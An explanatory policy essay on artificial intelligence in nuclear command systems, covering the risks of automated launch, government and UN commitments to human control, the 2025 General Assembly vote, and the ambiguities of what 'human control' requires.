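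But the system would have to judge whether an attack was under way, a task that failed nearly every test in the table. In the earlier example with two sensors, a machine that launched whenever both sensors raised an alarm in peacetime would start about nine nuclear wars by mistake for each real attack it answered. If the president switched it on only in a crisis, about one launch in 12 would still be a mistake, and that figure depends on guesses about how often sensors fail together.

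Choosing a response in advance is also hard. The president would have to decide what the machine should do about a single missile, an accidental launch or an attack on an ally, and would certainly overlook something. In a strange case, the program would apply whichever rule fit best, even where a duty officer could hesitate.

The strongest objection to automating launch is that the United States already has submarines, successors and airborne command posts to deal with the same fear, and can strengthen them if they are too weak. A country without secure submarines has a better argument for automation, but it would do better to follow Perimeter, which requires both nuclear explosions and human officers for a launch, than to let a machine launch on warning.

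### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed state has publicly claimed a right to let AI start a nuclear war, but the main promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Date | Who | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Nuclear Posture Review | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
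| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress, defence authorisation act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out the president's decision, which AI should not compromise | Statement of policy in law |
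| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command systems, including those that use AI | Non-binding resolution |

The American posture review promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. The three Western powers made a similar commitment in a UN working paper the same year, though Shanahan points out that it does not mention AI. He adds that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained the same commitment, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

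Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 16 November 2024 on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was important because China had not joined the Western commitment, but the agreed wording is narrower than that commitment because it leaves out the actions that inform the decision.

The American law makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine. Changing the law would take another act of Congress, whereas a later president can replace a posture review without one. But the policy statement sets no penalty and doesn't identify any task that AI may not do.

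### The General Assembly vote

Mexico put forward the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) "demands" human control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they will carry them out. It does not ban AI from nuclear command, and Mexico's delegate assured the committee that it created no new mechanism or process (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

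The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no, all but China, India and Pakistan.

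In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France objected on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The three governments also repeated their 2022 commitment, so they were not voting against human control. Russia, Israel and the others may have had different reasons.

The objection has some merit. The resolution mentions benefits for verifying disarmament but says nothing about better early warning. Japan abstained, citing the balance between risks and opportunities, and even Switzerland, which voted yes, wanted more about how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that the Swiss delegate also said the text did not address what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt also voted yes but, by contrast, regretted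 that Mexico had given up much of the original ambition and that the nuclear powers still did not support the text.

It is harder to see why a missing paragraph about benefits justified voting no instead of abstaining, since the demand for human control closely resembles what the three governments say they already do. They may have disliked being asked to report on their safeguards, or that the demand covers the whole command system, but they mention neither in their statement.

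Writers sometimes link this vote to an American objection that actually concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the United States had supported in a similar form the year before. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes that objection, a warning against "a global governance regime" for AI. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the American delegation also called attempts to determine AI's future at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. Britain and France were not among the five countries that opposed the companion resolution, which suggests that their concern was with the nuclear resolution in particular.

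### What 2026 added

Governments talked more about military AI in 2026 but agreed on little new about nuclear command. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference in May without a consensus (Jiji Press, 2026). In June, diplomats and campaigners met in Geneva for an informal exchange of views, the first discussion under UN auspices devoted to military AI (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

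India made the clearest new national statement. Its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also accepted that AI in nuclear command raised "real questions". Like the US-China statement, the principle he endorsed covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

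The United States told the committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The UN still announced a new initiative on military AI that month. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes it as a response to dire concerns about the technology.

The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further than India. At their first review conference, they called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and listed early warning among the systems where AI could increase the danger. WSOC-TV reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The countries most willing to adopt broad language remain those without nuclear command systems.

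### What "human control" leaves open

Suppose software discards most of the tracks, combines the rest, reports a 95% chance of attack and drafts three responses, and the president picks one. This is consistent with the US-China statement because a person decided to use nuclear weapons, even though the software selected or produced everything the president saw.

The 2022 American wording offers more protection because it also covers actions "critical" to informing the decision, but somebody has to decide which actions those are. Filtering satellite tracks may seem like routine data processing, but the filter could discard a real missile. Keeping a human in the loop could also mean only that an officer presses a button to accept each result, with no way to judge it.

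It is just as unclear which systems count as part of nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The same month, the Space Force accepted the FORGE warning software, which its contractor says uses AI. Both statements could be true if Shanahan did not count that kind of processing as direct integration. In that case, a promise about "nuclear command systems" might not cover the software that first reports an attack.

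It might also leave out the ordinary intelligence software that, as Shanahan warns, can shape nuclear decisions unnoticed. General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would speed up decisions while remaining subordinate to human authority. That description fits nearly every arrangement in the task table except automatic launch.

More human involvement doesn't always help. Shanahan thinks dismissing a machine's contribution in favour of instinct could be just as calamitous in a nuclear crisis. A useful promise would therefore cover the conditions in which people decide. A government could commit to keeping direct sensor displays, telling the president which parts of an assessment came from AI, and letting officers report an attack as unconfirmed when the software disagrees with the sensors. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements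 that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

Other governments would still have trouble checking such a promise. Fujimoto and Benz contrast checking software with checking missiles. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the outwardly identical SS-25, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement shows what a neural network will do, and methods for examining its internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince every expert. A government is also unlikely to let a rival inspect its command software, and could change the software after the inspectors left.

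Publishing the safeguards would still be useful within a country, because legislators and military inspectors with security clearance could check whether the direct displays exist and whether crews practise without AI. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) identifies rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the UN resolution can achieve, but neither would stop a government from inspecting its own system.
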